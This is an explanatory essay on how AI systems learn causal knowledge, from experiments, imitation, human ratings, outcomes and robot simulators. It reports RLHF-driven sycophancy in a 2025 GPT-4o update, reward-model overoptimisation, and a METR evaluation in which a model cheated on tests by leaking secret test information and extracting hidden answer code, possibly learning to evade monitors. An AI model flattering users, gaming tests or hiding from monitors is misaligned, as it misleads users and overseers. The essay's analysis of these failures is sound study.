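*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012; first presented in 2005) proves that if an experimenter can randomize any number of *N* variables at once, about $\log_2(N)+1$ experiments are enough to find out which variables influence which, and in the worst case she needs that many. If she can randomize only one variable at a time, she needs *N* − 1.

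Their method depends on what an experiment reveals about a pair of variables. If the experimenter randomizes only one, she learns whether it influences the other. If she randomizes neither, she learns whether they are directly connected, but perhaps not in which direction. If she randomizes both, she learns nothing about the pair. With eight variables, one approach is to number them from 000 to 111 in binary and run three experiments. She randomizes the variables whose first digit is 1 in the first experiment, those whose second digit is 1 in the second, and those whose third digit is 1 in the third. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair there is an experiment in which she randomizes exactly one of the two. She randomizes variable 111 every time, so she needs a fourth round, in which she only watches, to find out what influences it.

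For 1,024 variables, this takes 11 experiments instead of 1,023. The proof assumes no hidden common causes, no feedback loops and no bias in which cases get recorded. It also assumes that each experiment reveals exactly which variables are statistically independent, which in practice could take thousands of measurements. Few laboratories can randomize 512 things at once. Eberhardt and colleagues mention genes, several of which biologists can suppress together, though suppressing a gene is not the same as randomizing it. If each experiment can intervene on at most eight variables, their formula gives 319 experiments for 1,024 variables, still less than a third of 1,023. Needing fewer experiments matters because, as *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) emphasizes, real trials are often slow, costly and hard to run in parallel.

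### Why copying an expert can fail

When a learner that has only watched starts to act, its actions may also take it into situations that its data never covered. Suppose a program learns to drive from recordings of a good driver. The driver never goes onto the grass, so the recordings don't show how to get off it. If the program drifts onto the grass once, it may do badly for the rest of the trip.

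*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates an earlier bound by Ross and Bagnell on how many mistakes a copy of an expert can make. If the copy errs with probability *ε* per step in situations the expert would encounter, then over *T* steps it can make up to about $T^2\varepsilon$ mistakes. One factor of *T* comes from the number of steps where the copy can first go wrong, and the other from the number of steps after that, which it can also get wrong. If the error rate is 0.1% and the copy never recovers, it will make about 5 mistakes on average in 100 steps and about 19, almost four times as many, in 200.

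Their solution, DAgger, lets the program drive. An expert then labels the situations it got into with what she would have done, and the program trains on both the old and new examples. After enough rounds, the bound falls to roughly $uT\varepsilon$, where *u* is the most that one mistake can add to the total error if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If she can always get back on the road within a few steps, *u* is small and mistakes grow only in proportion to *T*. If the mistake is driving off a cliff, *u* may be as large as *T*, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than the original one. DAgger also needs an expert who is willing to keep labelling. The program's actions determine which situations she sees, but the corrections still come from human judgement.

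Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that copying is often less fragile than the $T^2$ bound suggests. They train the copy with the logarithmic score that language models use in pretraining, and limit the chance that it departs from the expert anywhere in a run, rather than at each step separately. The number of recordings needed then grows in proportion to *T*, and having the expert correct the learner can't improve on this without further assumptions. The result requires an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation and follows the same rule at every step, and a learner that can represent that rule exactly. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks didn't make the copies worse relative to the expert.

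People rarely meet those conditions. A driver may pass a parked car one day and wait behind it the next. Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth can be unavoidable for experts who vary like this. They also expect interaction with the expert to have practical benefits that current theory doesn't capture.

A learner can sometimes learn from the results of its own actions instead of an expert's corrections. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took recordings of experts doing tasks such as booking flights on websites. At each step, they had a language model propose other actions, carried those out, and recorded what happened. If the model entered an invalid date, for example, the site returned an error message. In one version they trained the model to predict these results before training it on the expert's actions, and in another they had it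 explain why the expert's choice was better. Without any rewards, both versions beat pure imitation in all eight environments, and matched it or did better with half as many expert recordings or fewer. Some of the gain may come from having more data, since there could be up to ten times as many of these extra records as expert ones.

### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

In *Shaking the foundations* (2021), Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind described a subtler failure, which they called self-delusion. A model that learns from recordings of a well-informed person correctly learns that her actions are evidence about what she knows. When the model acts, it may treat its own actions as the same kind of evidence, although it chose them without having that knowledge.

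A machine has two restart switches. The better one works 75% of the time and the other 25%, and which is better varies from machine to machine. A technician usually knows which is better and presses it 90% of the time. A model trained on her logs faces a new machine. It doesn't know which switch is better, so it picks one at random. It presses the left switch, and the machine doesn't start.

The failure is evidence against the left switch, by odds of 3 to 1. But in the logs, a press of the left switch was evidence in its favour, by 9 to 1. If the model treats its own press the same way, it will conclude from the press and the failure together that the left switch is better, by 3 to 1. So it will probably press left again, and each further failure will make it more confident in the left switch. After three failures, its odds will be 27 to 1 in favour of the left switch, when they should be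 27 to 1 against.

In Pearl's notation, the model should use *P(left is better | do(press left))*, which is still 50%, because pressing a switch doesn't make it the better one. Ortega and colleagues show that training can teach this distinction if the teacher supplies the action she would have taken in the situation the model's actions produced, much as the expert does in DAgger. The same mistake might explain some chatbot errors. A model that guesses 640 °C for a melting point may go on to write as if the figure came from someone who had looked it up. Reinforcement learning on a model's own answers probably reduces the problem, since it penalizes guesses that turn out badly.

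### Learning from other people's experiments

The best objection to this argument is that written records contain many interventions. If one line of the control panel's log reads "lit the lamp by hand, valve stayed shut", it gives a careful reader the kind of information that a million ordinary lines lacked. Scientific papers report many such interventions. A passive learner is therefore not confined to Pearl's lowest level, though it can only read the results of experiments that somebody has run.

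A system trained on records of experiments might also learn how to run new ones. Lampinen and colleagues tested this in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023). They built small artificial systems of five variables, A to E, each with a different pattern of influences. An expert program first set variables to find out which ones affected which. It then received a goal, such as making one variable as large as possible, and used what it had found. A second program learned only by imitating records of these runs. In the training systems, D never influenced E, though other variables could make the two correlate.

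The researchers then let the trained program act in new systems where D had the strongest influence on E, with the goal of maximizing E. The program experimented, found D's influence and used it. It did nearly as well as an ideal strategy and better than rules of thumb based on correlation. If it had only memorized which variables cause which, it would have left D alone. Lampinen and colleagues also found that a language model could learn an experimental strategy from a few examples in its prompt, particularly when the examples came with explanations.

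This is good evidence that a learner can experiment well without having experimented during training. It is weaker evidence that a learner can do without experiments altogether, since the program in the five-variable test had to intervene in each new system to find out how it worked. Its training records also contained complete experiments by an expert who always proceeded sensibly, and published papers are rarely so complete.

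### What a robust agent must know

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent that keeps making good decisions when conditions change must have learned an approximately correct causal model of its environment, and that this model becomes exact as the agent's decisions become perfect.

The proof extracts the model from the agent's choices. In a simple version with the lamp and valve, the engineer tells an agent that she is about to light the lamp by hand, and offers it a ticket that pays $1 if the valve is open. She varies the price. If the agent buys below 80 cents and refuses above, its choices show that it puts *P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1))* at 0.8. If it switches at 50 cents, it believes the valve controls the lamp. An imperfect agent that never gives up more than 5 cents of expected profit could switch anywhere from 75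 to 85 cents in the first case, which still distinguishes the two wirings.

The theorem requires the agent to do well across a very wide range of changes and to know what has changed. It also covers only decisions that don't affect the variables the outcome depends on, such as a bet on the valve, which doesn't move it. Few real systems have shown anything close to the robustness the theorem requires. For instance, the planetary model that Vafa and colleagues tested predicted orbits very well but had no usable law of force.

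The theorem also doesn't require the agent to have learned by experimenting. It could have read the wiring diagram. But Bareinboim and colleagues' result implies that the agent can't have learned from ordinary observations alone. It also needed its own interventions, reports of other people's interventions, or assumptions that happened to be right.

### How well language models choose experiments

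An experimenter can estimate how useful an experiment will be before running it by calculating how much the result will reduce her uncertainty on average. If the engineer thinks the two wirings equally likely, lighting the lamp once provides about 0.07 bits of information on average, while reading another line of the log provides none. *BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure in ten simulated environments based on scientific models from fields such as psychology and ecology. A language model chooses what to measure, sees the result, and eventually has to predict new results and explain what it has found. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, struggled both to choose informative experiments and to work out the underlying model. Letting it build explicit statistical models didn't reliably help.

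GX-Chen and colleagues found a more specific weakness in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (2025). They used a puzzle from child psychology in which a machine lights up when the right objects are on it, and the player has to find out which objects matter. Sometimes any one of the special objects is enough, and sometimes it takes two together. Language models usually worked out the first kind of rule but had persistent trouble with the second, as adult humans do. The second kind is harder to think of and also harder to discover by experiment, because a player who tries four objects one at a time will see the machine stay dark every time.

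Both studies tested models now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to current models' abilities. In the second study, GX-Chen and colleagues also found a fairly easy way to considerably reduce the models' bias towards the simpler rule. They had the models list many possible rules, cross off those that the results had ruled out, and choose actions to eliminate more. The models could evidently represent the harder rule all along, but they seldom tested it without this procedure.

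## Feedback from human judgement and feedback from outcomes

Experiments take time and materials, and for many questions, such as how to word a letter of complaint, no experiment would settle which answer is best. Developers therefore train chatbots partly on people's opinions of the chatbots' answers. Collecting opinions takes much less time and money than waiting for consequences, but the model learns what people approve of, which may differ from what works.

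### From preferences to a reward

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model first writes two answers to the same question, and a rater picks the better one.

Developers then fit a reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single number instead of text. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the standard assumption, which is that the chance of a rater preferring answer *y* to answer *y′* depends only on the difference between their rewards:

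$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

If raters prefer *y* three times out of four, the best-fitting difference in scores is about 1.1, because $e^{1.1}$ is about 3. Fitting lowers the surprisal of the raters' choices, as pretraining does for text. The reward model is useful because, once trained, it can also score answers that nobody has rated.

Finally, developers use the reward model's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. The objective includes a penalty for moving away from the original model:

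$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

The KL divergence measures how far the new model π has moved from the old one. It is the average, over answers the new model gives, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under the new model and its probability under the old one. A larger *β* weakens the penalty, so training can move the model further to increase the reward. Developers can also use best-of-*n* sampling, in which they leave the language model unchanged, have it write *n* answers and keep the one the reward model scores highest.

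### The prejudgement ceiling

Silver and Sutton claim that training on raters' prejudgement usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because an agent can't discover strategies that its raters undervalue. They want grounded rewards instead, which can still come from people. For example, someone's opinion that a cake was tasty is grounded because it depends on how the cake turned out, whereas an expert who approves the recipe after only reading it is prejudging.

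Suppose heating an alloy twice makes it stronger than heating it once, but metallurgists consider the second heating a waste of time and prefer the single treatment in 70% of comparisons. The reward model will learn a reward difference of about 0.85 in favour of the worse method. Another 100,000 ratings would make that estimate more precise, but it would still favour the single treatment.

People can often recognize a good answer that they couldn't have produced, such as a short proof, so a model trained on their judgements may end up better than any of them. Silver and Sutton therefore go too far when they write that agents trained this way cannot go beyond existing human knowledge. But such a model can't learn to prefer something that looks worse to the people judging it. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that some commentators first took for a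 mistake, and it went on to win the game. If raters had scored each move, their feedback would probably have trained AlphaGo not to play it.

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) directly compared experts' judgements of research ideas with the results of carrying them out. The ideas were for research on language models, some written by experts and others by an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. After experts had scored the ideas, the team recruited 43 researchers and assigned each a random idea within their preferred topics. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their assigned ideas. Other experts then reviewed the finished projects without knowing who or what had proposed the ideas.

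| Average score for effectiveness (1–10) | Before the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| 19 ideas from experts | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 24 ideas from the AI agent | 6.0 | 4.1 |

Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on all four measures the study compared. The AI's ideas ended up scoring lower than the experts', but with 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. The later scores were also expert opinions, but the reviewers had seen the experimental results. A system rewarded with the first set of scores would have learned to write more ideas like the AI's.

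### What happens when a model optimises a judge

A reward model makes mistakes beyond those of its raters, and training against it favours answers it scores too highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used one large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They could then optimise against a small model and score the results with the gold model.

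The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. For best-of-*n* sampling, the gold score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta_{\text{o}}\,d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where α describes the initial gain and $\beta_{\text{o}}$ the damage from over-optimisation. The score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta_{\text{o}}$, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, then tested it at up to 60,000, where it still held. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. Penalizing divergence did not measurably help in their setup, beyond stopping the process earlier.

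Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. If the reward is true quality plus unrelated noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread, an answer that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model may give an even higher score to an answer that is far too long. They had seen optimised models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

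These experiments used GPT-3 models, and later work has filled in what they left open. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their simplified model, the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with spread σ, and the gain over the original model is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

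Here *M* is the number of comparisons, *K* the permitted KL divergence and *p* the share of all answers that are relevant to a particular question. The second term arises because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers. The comparisons can do no more than identify the best of these, and the best of a large sample improves very slowly as the sample grows. With *p* = 1, the gain is at most 3.9σ for a thousand comparisons and 5.4σ for a million, an increase of less than 40%.

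The theory treats the quality of each answer as independent, so rating one reveals nothing about another. Real reward models do generalize, so the formula could easily have failed in practice. Aouad and colleagues tested it with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters, and the best achievable score grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of *M*. For their smallest reward model, the plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, but growth in proportion to *M* or to its square root fitted far worse. The pattern persisted when random noise reversed a third of the labels. As in the 2022 experiments, a program made the judgements instead of people. Neither study includes the gap between what raters choose and what they want, which Gao and colleagues illustrate with a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping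 a ball.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, and Shapira and colleagues show how RLHF can turn a mild preference for agreement into a strong habit. Suppose a model agrees with a certain false belief 30% of the time and corrects it otherwise, and raters prefer the agreeing answer three times out of five. If all agreeing answers get one reward and all correcting answers another, optimisation gives

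$$\text{new odds of agreeing}=\frac{3}{7}\times\left(\frac{3}{2}\right)^{\beta}$$

The model agrees 39% of the time with *β* = 1, 76% with *β* = 5 and 96% with *β* = 10. At *β* = 5, it already agrees more often than the raters preferred agreement. A model that was reliable on the subject and originally agreed only once in 1,000 times would agree less than 1% of the time at *β* = 5, so the effect is greatest where the model was uncertain.

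In practice, rewards vary among correcting answers and among agreeing ones, which can make sycophancy worse. Even if correcting answers score higher on average, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can dominate under strong optimisation. Shapira and colleagues found that rewards favoured agreement on a considerable share of test prompts, and that these reward differences predicted which way the model's behaviour would shift. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. Their method does not remove the sycophancy the model already had.

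A public case of this occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not describe an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings.

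OpenAI's automated evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in advance seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI decided to release it based on the users' response. It finished the release on a Friday, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night to limit the damage, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

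This episode doesn't fit a simple contrast between human judgement and outcomes. Silver and Sutton include "likes" in their list of signals that the world supplies, and a thumbs-up comes from the person who received the answer, not from a hired rater. If the answer was a joke, the thumbs-up is feedback on a consequence, much like the cake eater's. But if ChatGPT has told someone to quit her job, she rates the advice before she has quit, so her rating is another prejudgement. OpenAI came close to this diagnosis in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), when it admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback. The best warning before release came from expert opinion, the kind of signal Silver and Sutton trust least.

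### Learning from what users correct

What a user does with an answer may be more informative than her rating of it. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the lack of an automatic test of success for agents working outside games and exams. An agent can edit a file and see that the file changed, but it can't tell from the file whether the change was what the owner needed. *Echo* uses the owner's corrections to judge whether the agent succeeded.

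Researchers tried this at Tencent Cloud with a tool that suggests code as programmers type. It had over 10,000 daily users, who each triggered an average of 273 suggestions a day. When the tool makes a suggestion, the system records the code immediately before and after the cursor. The programmer accepts the suggestion, alters it or ignores it and writes her own. The system tracks the code between the two recorded pieces until she moves to another file or changes those pieces, then saves it. A second language model trims the saved code to the length of one suggestion and checks it for errors. The tool's model then trains on the result by ordinary next-token prediction, so that next time it might suggest what the programmer ended up with.

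A thumbs-down shows only that something was wrong, while a correction includes a better answer. A correction is like an expert's label in DAgger, except that the programmer supplies it in the course of her own work. Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. In a version for users outside the company, it rose from 25.0% to 37.6%.

Dong and colleagues overstate their case when they describe their measures as impossible to game. A model could raise its acceptance rate by staying silent except when the next few characters were obvious. That probably didn't happen, since the AI's share of all code written also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%. A more serious problem is that the saved code is not necessarily good. They acknowledge that it may be a temporary compromise, such as a quick hack before a deadline. The system also saves the code when the programmer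 moves on, whether or not she has run it, which weakens their argument that corrections reflect reality because code has to run.

### How outcomes mislead

Running the code would give a signal that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but a model can satisfy such a signal without doing the task. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found this in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

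| How METR counts the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. The 95% interval for the middle estimate runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. The test programs ran as written, so the estimates differ only in which passes they count, and people had to decide that. METR was using the scores to measure the model, but a developer who used them as a training reward would have reinforced the exploits.

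Developers can penalise the cheating that monitors catch, but this makes the monitor another proxy for the model to optimise against. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly. It wrote that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

Other outcome signals measure real results but are too slow or noisy for an agent to learn much from them. Silver and Sutton suggest atmospheric carbon dioxide as a possible reward for an agent that works on global warming, but no single experiment would change it measurably. They also suggest headaches, which give quicker but noisy results. If one remedy relieves 70% of headaches and another 60%, a trial would need to treat about 350 headaches with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. A pharmacologist who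 knew both drugs could judge between them in a minute and would often be right.

Learning from outcomes also requires choosing what to measure. For a user who wants to get fitter, Silver and Sutton imagine a reward that combines heart rate, sleep and steps. An agent rewarded only for lowering resting heart rate could recommend beta blockers, which slow the heart without making anyone fitter. Silver and Sutton anticipate this sort of problem and propose a reward function that selects and weighs measurements according to the user's goal, and that changes when the user reports dissatisfaction. A little human feedback could then guide a lot of learning from measurements. This design is sensible, but it makes everything else depend on the user's satisfaction, and training for the GPT-4o update put too much weight on satisfaction. The design should work best when users notice quickly that something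 is wrong. Silver and Sutton say it wouldn't guarantee perfect alignment with what people want.

### Which errors each signal can correct

The table orders the signals by how much they depend on opinion, starting with those that depend on it most.

| Signal | What determines it | Errors it can correct | Errors it cannot correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | What experts know and notice | Known mistakes, overlooked hazards | Beliefs that experts wrongly share |
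| User behaviour | What users want, notice and tolerate | Answers that don't fit the user's situation | Harm that users notice late or never |
| Program tests | The tests' authors and the running program | Faults that the tests reach | Wrong requirements, untested cases, exploits |
| Physical measurement | The object and the instrument | False beliefs about the quantity measured | Anything the instrument doesn't measure |

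Suppose an AI system recommends strengthening a new alloy by heating it at 620 °C for an hour, and writes a program to control the furnace. The system has inferred from papers on similar alloys that this one melts at 640 °C, when it actually melts at 612 °C. A metallurgist reviews the plan and usefully adds that the furnace must keep air out. But she has read the same papers, so she approves the temperature.

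The foundry's staff then lower the setting by 5 degrees, as they always do, because their furnace runs hot. If the system trains on their correction, it will learn something that no paper contains, but it may wrongly apply the same adjustment to other furnaces. The program tests then catch a bug that would have heated the metal for 60 hours instead of 60 minutes. They also check that the temperature stays below the melting point, but someone has wrongly entered the melting point as 640, so the program passes. Even a proof checker, the strictest kind of program test, could only confirm that the program obeys the limit it was given.

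The sample melts, which corrects an error that got past the papers, the metallurgist, the staff and the tests, but this feedback comes last and ruins a batch of metal. If the system lowers the temperature and tries again, a strength test can show whether the treatment works. It won't show whether the treated alloy will corrode after ten years at sea, and the system will get no feedback on that unless somebody thinks to test for it.

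## Learning in simulators and on physical robots

A robot that learns by acting in the physical world drops things, falls over and breaks, so developers let robots make most of their early mistakes in simulators. A robot can learn real skills this way, just as a chess program can become far better at chess than the people who gave it the rules. But a chess program's rules define the game completely, whereas a robot simulator's figures for mass or friction may be wrong.

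Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026) ran into an error of this kind in *RoboBuilder*, a study from MIT. They simulated small robots made of building-brick parts and assumed that one type of pin joint could resist a twist of 24.5 newton-millimetres. When they hung weights from a real joint, it resisted only about 4.5. Every simulated trial had used the wrong figure, so more simulated trials could not have corrected it.

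### Randomized simulation

Developers rarely know the exact friction under a robot's feet, and it changes from floor to floor. Chip.pl, a Polish technology site, also mentions motors that respond with a slightly different delay and light that reaches the camera from an unexpected direction. A common remedy is to train on many values instead of one. Before each simulated run, the program draws the friction, the masses, the delays and so on at random from chosen ranges. If *ξ* stands for the values drawn and *R* for the reward that a controller *π* earns with them, training looks for

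$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\big[R(\pi,\xi)\big]$$

Suppose a robot's foot presses on the floor with a force of 100 newtons. If the friction coefficient is 0.5, the foot can push sideways with up to 50 newtons before it slips. A controller trained only at 0.5 may learn to push with 45 newtons, and will slip on a real floor where the coefficient is 0.4. If training draws the coefficient evenly from 0.3 to 0.7, the same push will slip in more than a third of runs, so the controller has to learn to push more gently, or to detect a slip and ease off.

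Randomization only helps with quantities that someone chose to vary. The MIT team's first simulator didn't model how brick joints separate under load, so varying the friction thousands of times would never have made the battery box fall off on a steep ramp, as it did on a real robot.

### Why walking transfers better than handling

According to the newsletter Understanding AI, practically every company that makes humanoid robots now teaches them to walk in simulation. In March 2025 the robotics company Figure described how a virtual copy of its robot made millions of attempts within hours, the equivalent of years of practice. The resulting controller worked on the physical robot. Skild, another robotics company, trained a controller for the equivalent of 1,000 years, and the controller could still operate a four-legged robot after engineers sawed the robot's legs in half.

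Handling objects is harder to learn by trial and error than walking because early attempts often earn no reward. A simulated robot learning to walk can earn more reward for staggering half a step than for falling at once, but a robot that waves its arm at random will practically never hammer in a nail. In a 2017 experiment that Understanding AI describes, a simulated robot failed to learn hammering when rewarded only for completing the task. With extra rewards for intermediate steps, it learned in 50 hours, but its technique was awkward. With 25 human demonstrations, it learned in about six hours and hammered better.

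Handling also depends on physics that is harder to simulate. A walking robot mostly deals with fairly hard ground and its own body, which its engineers can measure, while a robot that handles things has to deal with whatever it picks up, including cloth, rope and food. The awkward hammer grip probably wouldn't have worked with a real hammer, partly because the simulator did not model friction perfectly. Mistakes may also be easier to correct in walking, since a robot can make up for a bad step with the next one but can't undo breaking a glass.

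Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI tried to overcome this by varying the simulated environments. They generated 5,704 hours of simulated robots handling objects in 94,200 different environments. The model they trained on this data could do several tasks with a real robot, such as putting an apple on a plate. They limited the work to rigid and jointed objects, which current simulators model well enough, and left tight insertions and soft materials for later. Most of the experts Understanding AI interviewed were less optimistic about simulation than this team.

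### RoboBuilder

Nehme and colleagues measured how often success in a simulator carries over to a physical robot. They had four AI coding agents, running on Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, design robots to cross ten small obstacles, including a ramp, a rope, a wall and a seesaw, each at three levels of difficulty. For each robot, an agent chose from about 3,000 real parts and wrote a timed list of motor commands, which the robot carried out without sensors. The agent could run 30 simulations per task, and 30 more with a custom 3D-printed part if no design passed. The agents ran 16,427 simulations of 12,774 distinct robots. The team built 135 robots by hand, which took an estimated 240 hours including repairs and testing.

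The first simulator relied on estimates and public data about the parts. Fifteen of the first 22 designs passed in simulation, but none of the 15 crossed the real course in 44 tries. Tyres slipped, long frames sagged, joints pulled apart and gears lifted out of mesh. An agent running on Opus 5.5 then revised the simulator. It asked people for bench measurements, including the one that exposed the weak pin joint, and compared videos of real runs with simulations of the same runs. The revised simulator correctly predicted 35 of 38 real runs, including 9 of 10 that the agent hadn't used to fit it. But those 10 runs were used in deciding which revisions to keep, so new designs are a better test.

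| Level | Designs that passed in simulation | Crossed the real course |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 39 | 30 (77%) |
| 2 | 28 | 19 (68%) |
| 3 (hardest) | 19 | 8 (42%) |
| All | 86 | 57 (66%) |

A design counted as crossing if it succeeded in one of up to three tries. The 66% figure is based on 86 of the 135 robots. The team built most of the others to improve the simulator or to test redesigns.

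Most of the failed robots stalled at a step, edge or wall, fell off, tipped over or ended up hanging under the rope. The causes included uneven assembly, drivetrains built too tight, frames that flexed, bad timing, parts that worked loose and errors in the simulated courses. Some of these problems would remain even if the simulated physics were correct, because the simulator models the robot as designed, while the real course tests one hand-assembled copy.

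The agents kept changing their designs until one passed in the simulator, so bad designs that pass because of a flaw in the simulator will be overrepresented among those that pass. Optimizing against a reward model similarly favours answers that the model scores too highly. This selection effect may also partly explain why the simulator's predictions were correct for 9 of 10 validation runs but for only two thirds of the designs that passed in it.

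The researchers then returned each design that had failed on level 1 or 2 to the agent that made it, along with the videos. The agent could make a small change to its copy of the simulator, as long as the old design then failed in simulation as it had in reality. Each redesign also had to pass at least three of five simulations with randomly varied motor strength and timing. After the spoked wheels of Opus 5.5's robot spun against a ridge, for example, the model lowered the friction of hard plastic on the ridges from 0.39 to 0.30. Its new design, with wheel-like rotating legs, crossed. Overall, failures fell from 18 to 5, and the share of designs that crossed rose from 73% to 93%.

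It is less clear how much the videos contributed. The agents replaced 13 of the 18 failed designs with successful ones, a 72% success rate that is almost exactly the same as for first designs at these levels. Second attempts without video might have succeeded as often, although these were presumably the harder cases. A comparison group that redesigned without videos would help settle this. Nehme and colleagues also point out that the agents redesigned for the same course they had failed on, so the result measures recovery from a known failure rather than success on new problems.

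The simulator can also underestimate a design. The researchers generally couldn't tell how many good designs had failed in simulation, because they built only those that had passed. But each agent also designed a single robot for all ten easy obstacles, and the researchers tested it on every course, whether or not it had passed there in simulation. Two of the four robots crossed six obstacles in reality but only five in simulation.

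In the study, the best model without a simulator solved 2 of the 30 tasks with a single answer, while Opus 5.5 solved 24 using a simulator. Two automatic search methods, which had the same simulator but no engineering knowledge, solved none within the same number of simulations. To find designs worth building, the agents needed both the simulator and engineering knowledge, most of which they presumably got from human writing.

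### The shortage of robot data

Developers would like to train robots on records of real tasks, as they train language models on text, but few such records exist. Understanding AI reports that ABC-130K, the largest open dataset of robots performing tasks, contains 3,500 hours. A small child is awake for longer than that in a year. Haddadin and colleagues consider well-documented physical interactions with measured outcomes even scarcer than raw data.

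Companies are paying people to produce the missing robot data. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot directly. A reporter for Understanding AI watched men in China wearing virtual reality headsets steer humanoid robots to open fridges, sweep up trash and move pillows. The data comes from the robot's own motors and cameras, but each hour of it takes an hour of both a person's and a robot's time.

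Cameras worn by workers are cheaper. In May the startup Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free, with cameras under the brims of its cleaners' baseball caps, and planned to sell the recordings to robotics companies. Such video can cover thousands of real homes, but it doesn't show how hard a cleaner presses on a sponge, and a robot's gripper can't copy every movement of a human hand. As a compromise, instrumented gloves and exoskeletons record the worker's actions in more detail and restrict her to movements a robot could make.

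All three routes are human-mediated, since a person chooses every movement. Robots working on their own could collect far more data. A thousand of them, working eight hours a day, would record 8,000 hours daily, more than twice the total in ABC-130K. But nobody will keep a thousand robots at work unless they are useful, and making them useful probably takes a lot of data. Deepak Pathak, Skild's chief executive, described this to Understanding AI as a "chicken-and-egg problem".

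One solution is to start with jobs narrow enough for today's robots, such as moving goods in a warehouse or samples in a laboratory. According to Chip.pl, Amazon has more than a million robots in its logistics network, although it doesn't claim to have trained one model on data from all of them. But a robot learns mostly about the job it already does, so even data from a million warehouse robots could provide almost no information about folding shirts.

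### How much action data a robot needs

Ordinary video is plentiful, so it matters how much a robot can learn from watching it. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta, including Yann LeCun, trained a model on over a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and had the model predict an internal representation of the missing parts instead of the pixels, so it could ignore unpredictable details such as the position of every blade of grass.

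These videos contain no robot commands. The researchers therefore trained a second, smaller network on less than 62 hours of recordings of robot arms, which included the arms' movements. This network predicts how the internal code of the scene will change if the arm makes a particular movement. To use it, a person supplies a picture of the desired result, and the system looks for the action

$$a^{*}=\arg\min_{a}\ \big\lVert P(E(\text{now}),a)-E(\text{goal})\big\rVert$$

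where *E* turns a picture into its code and *P* predicts the code after action *a*. The system acts, takes a new picture and plans again. It could grasp objects and move them from place to place with arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data, and it had received no reward for these tasks.

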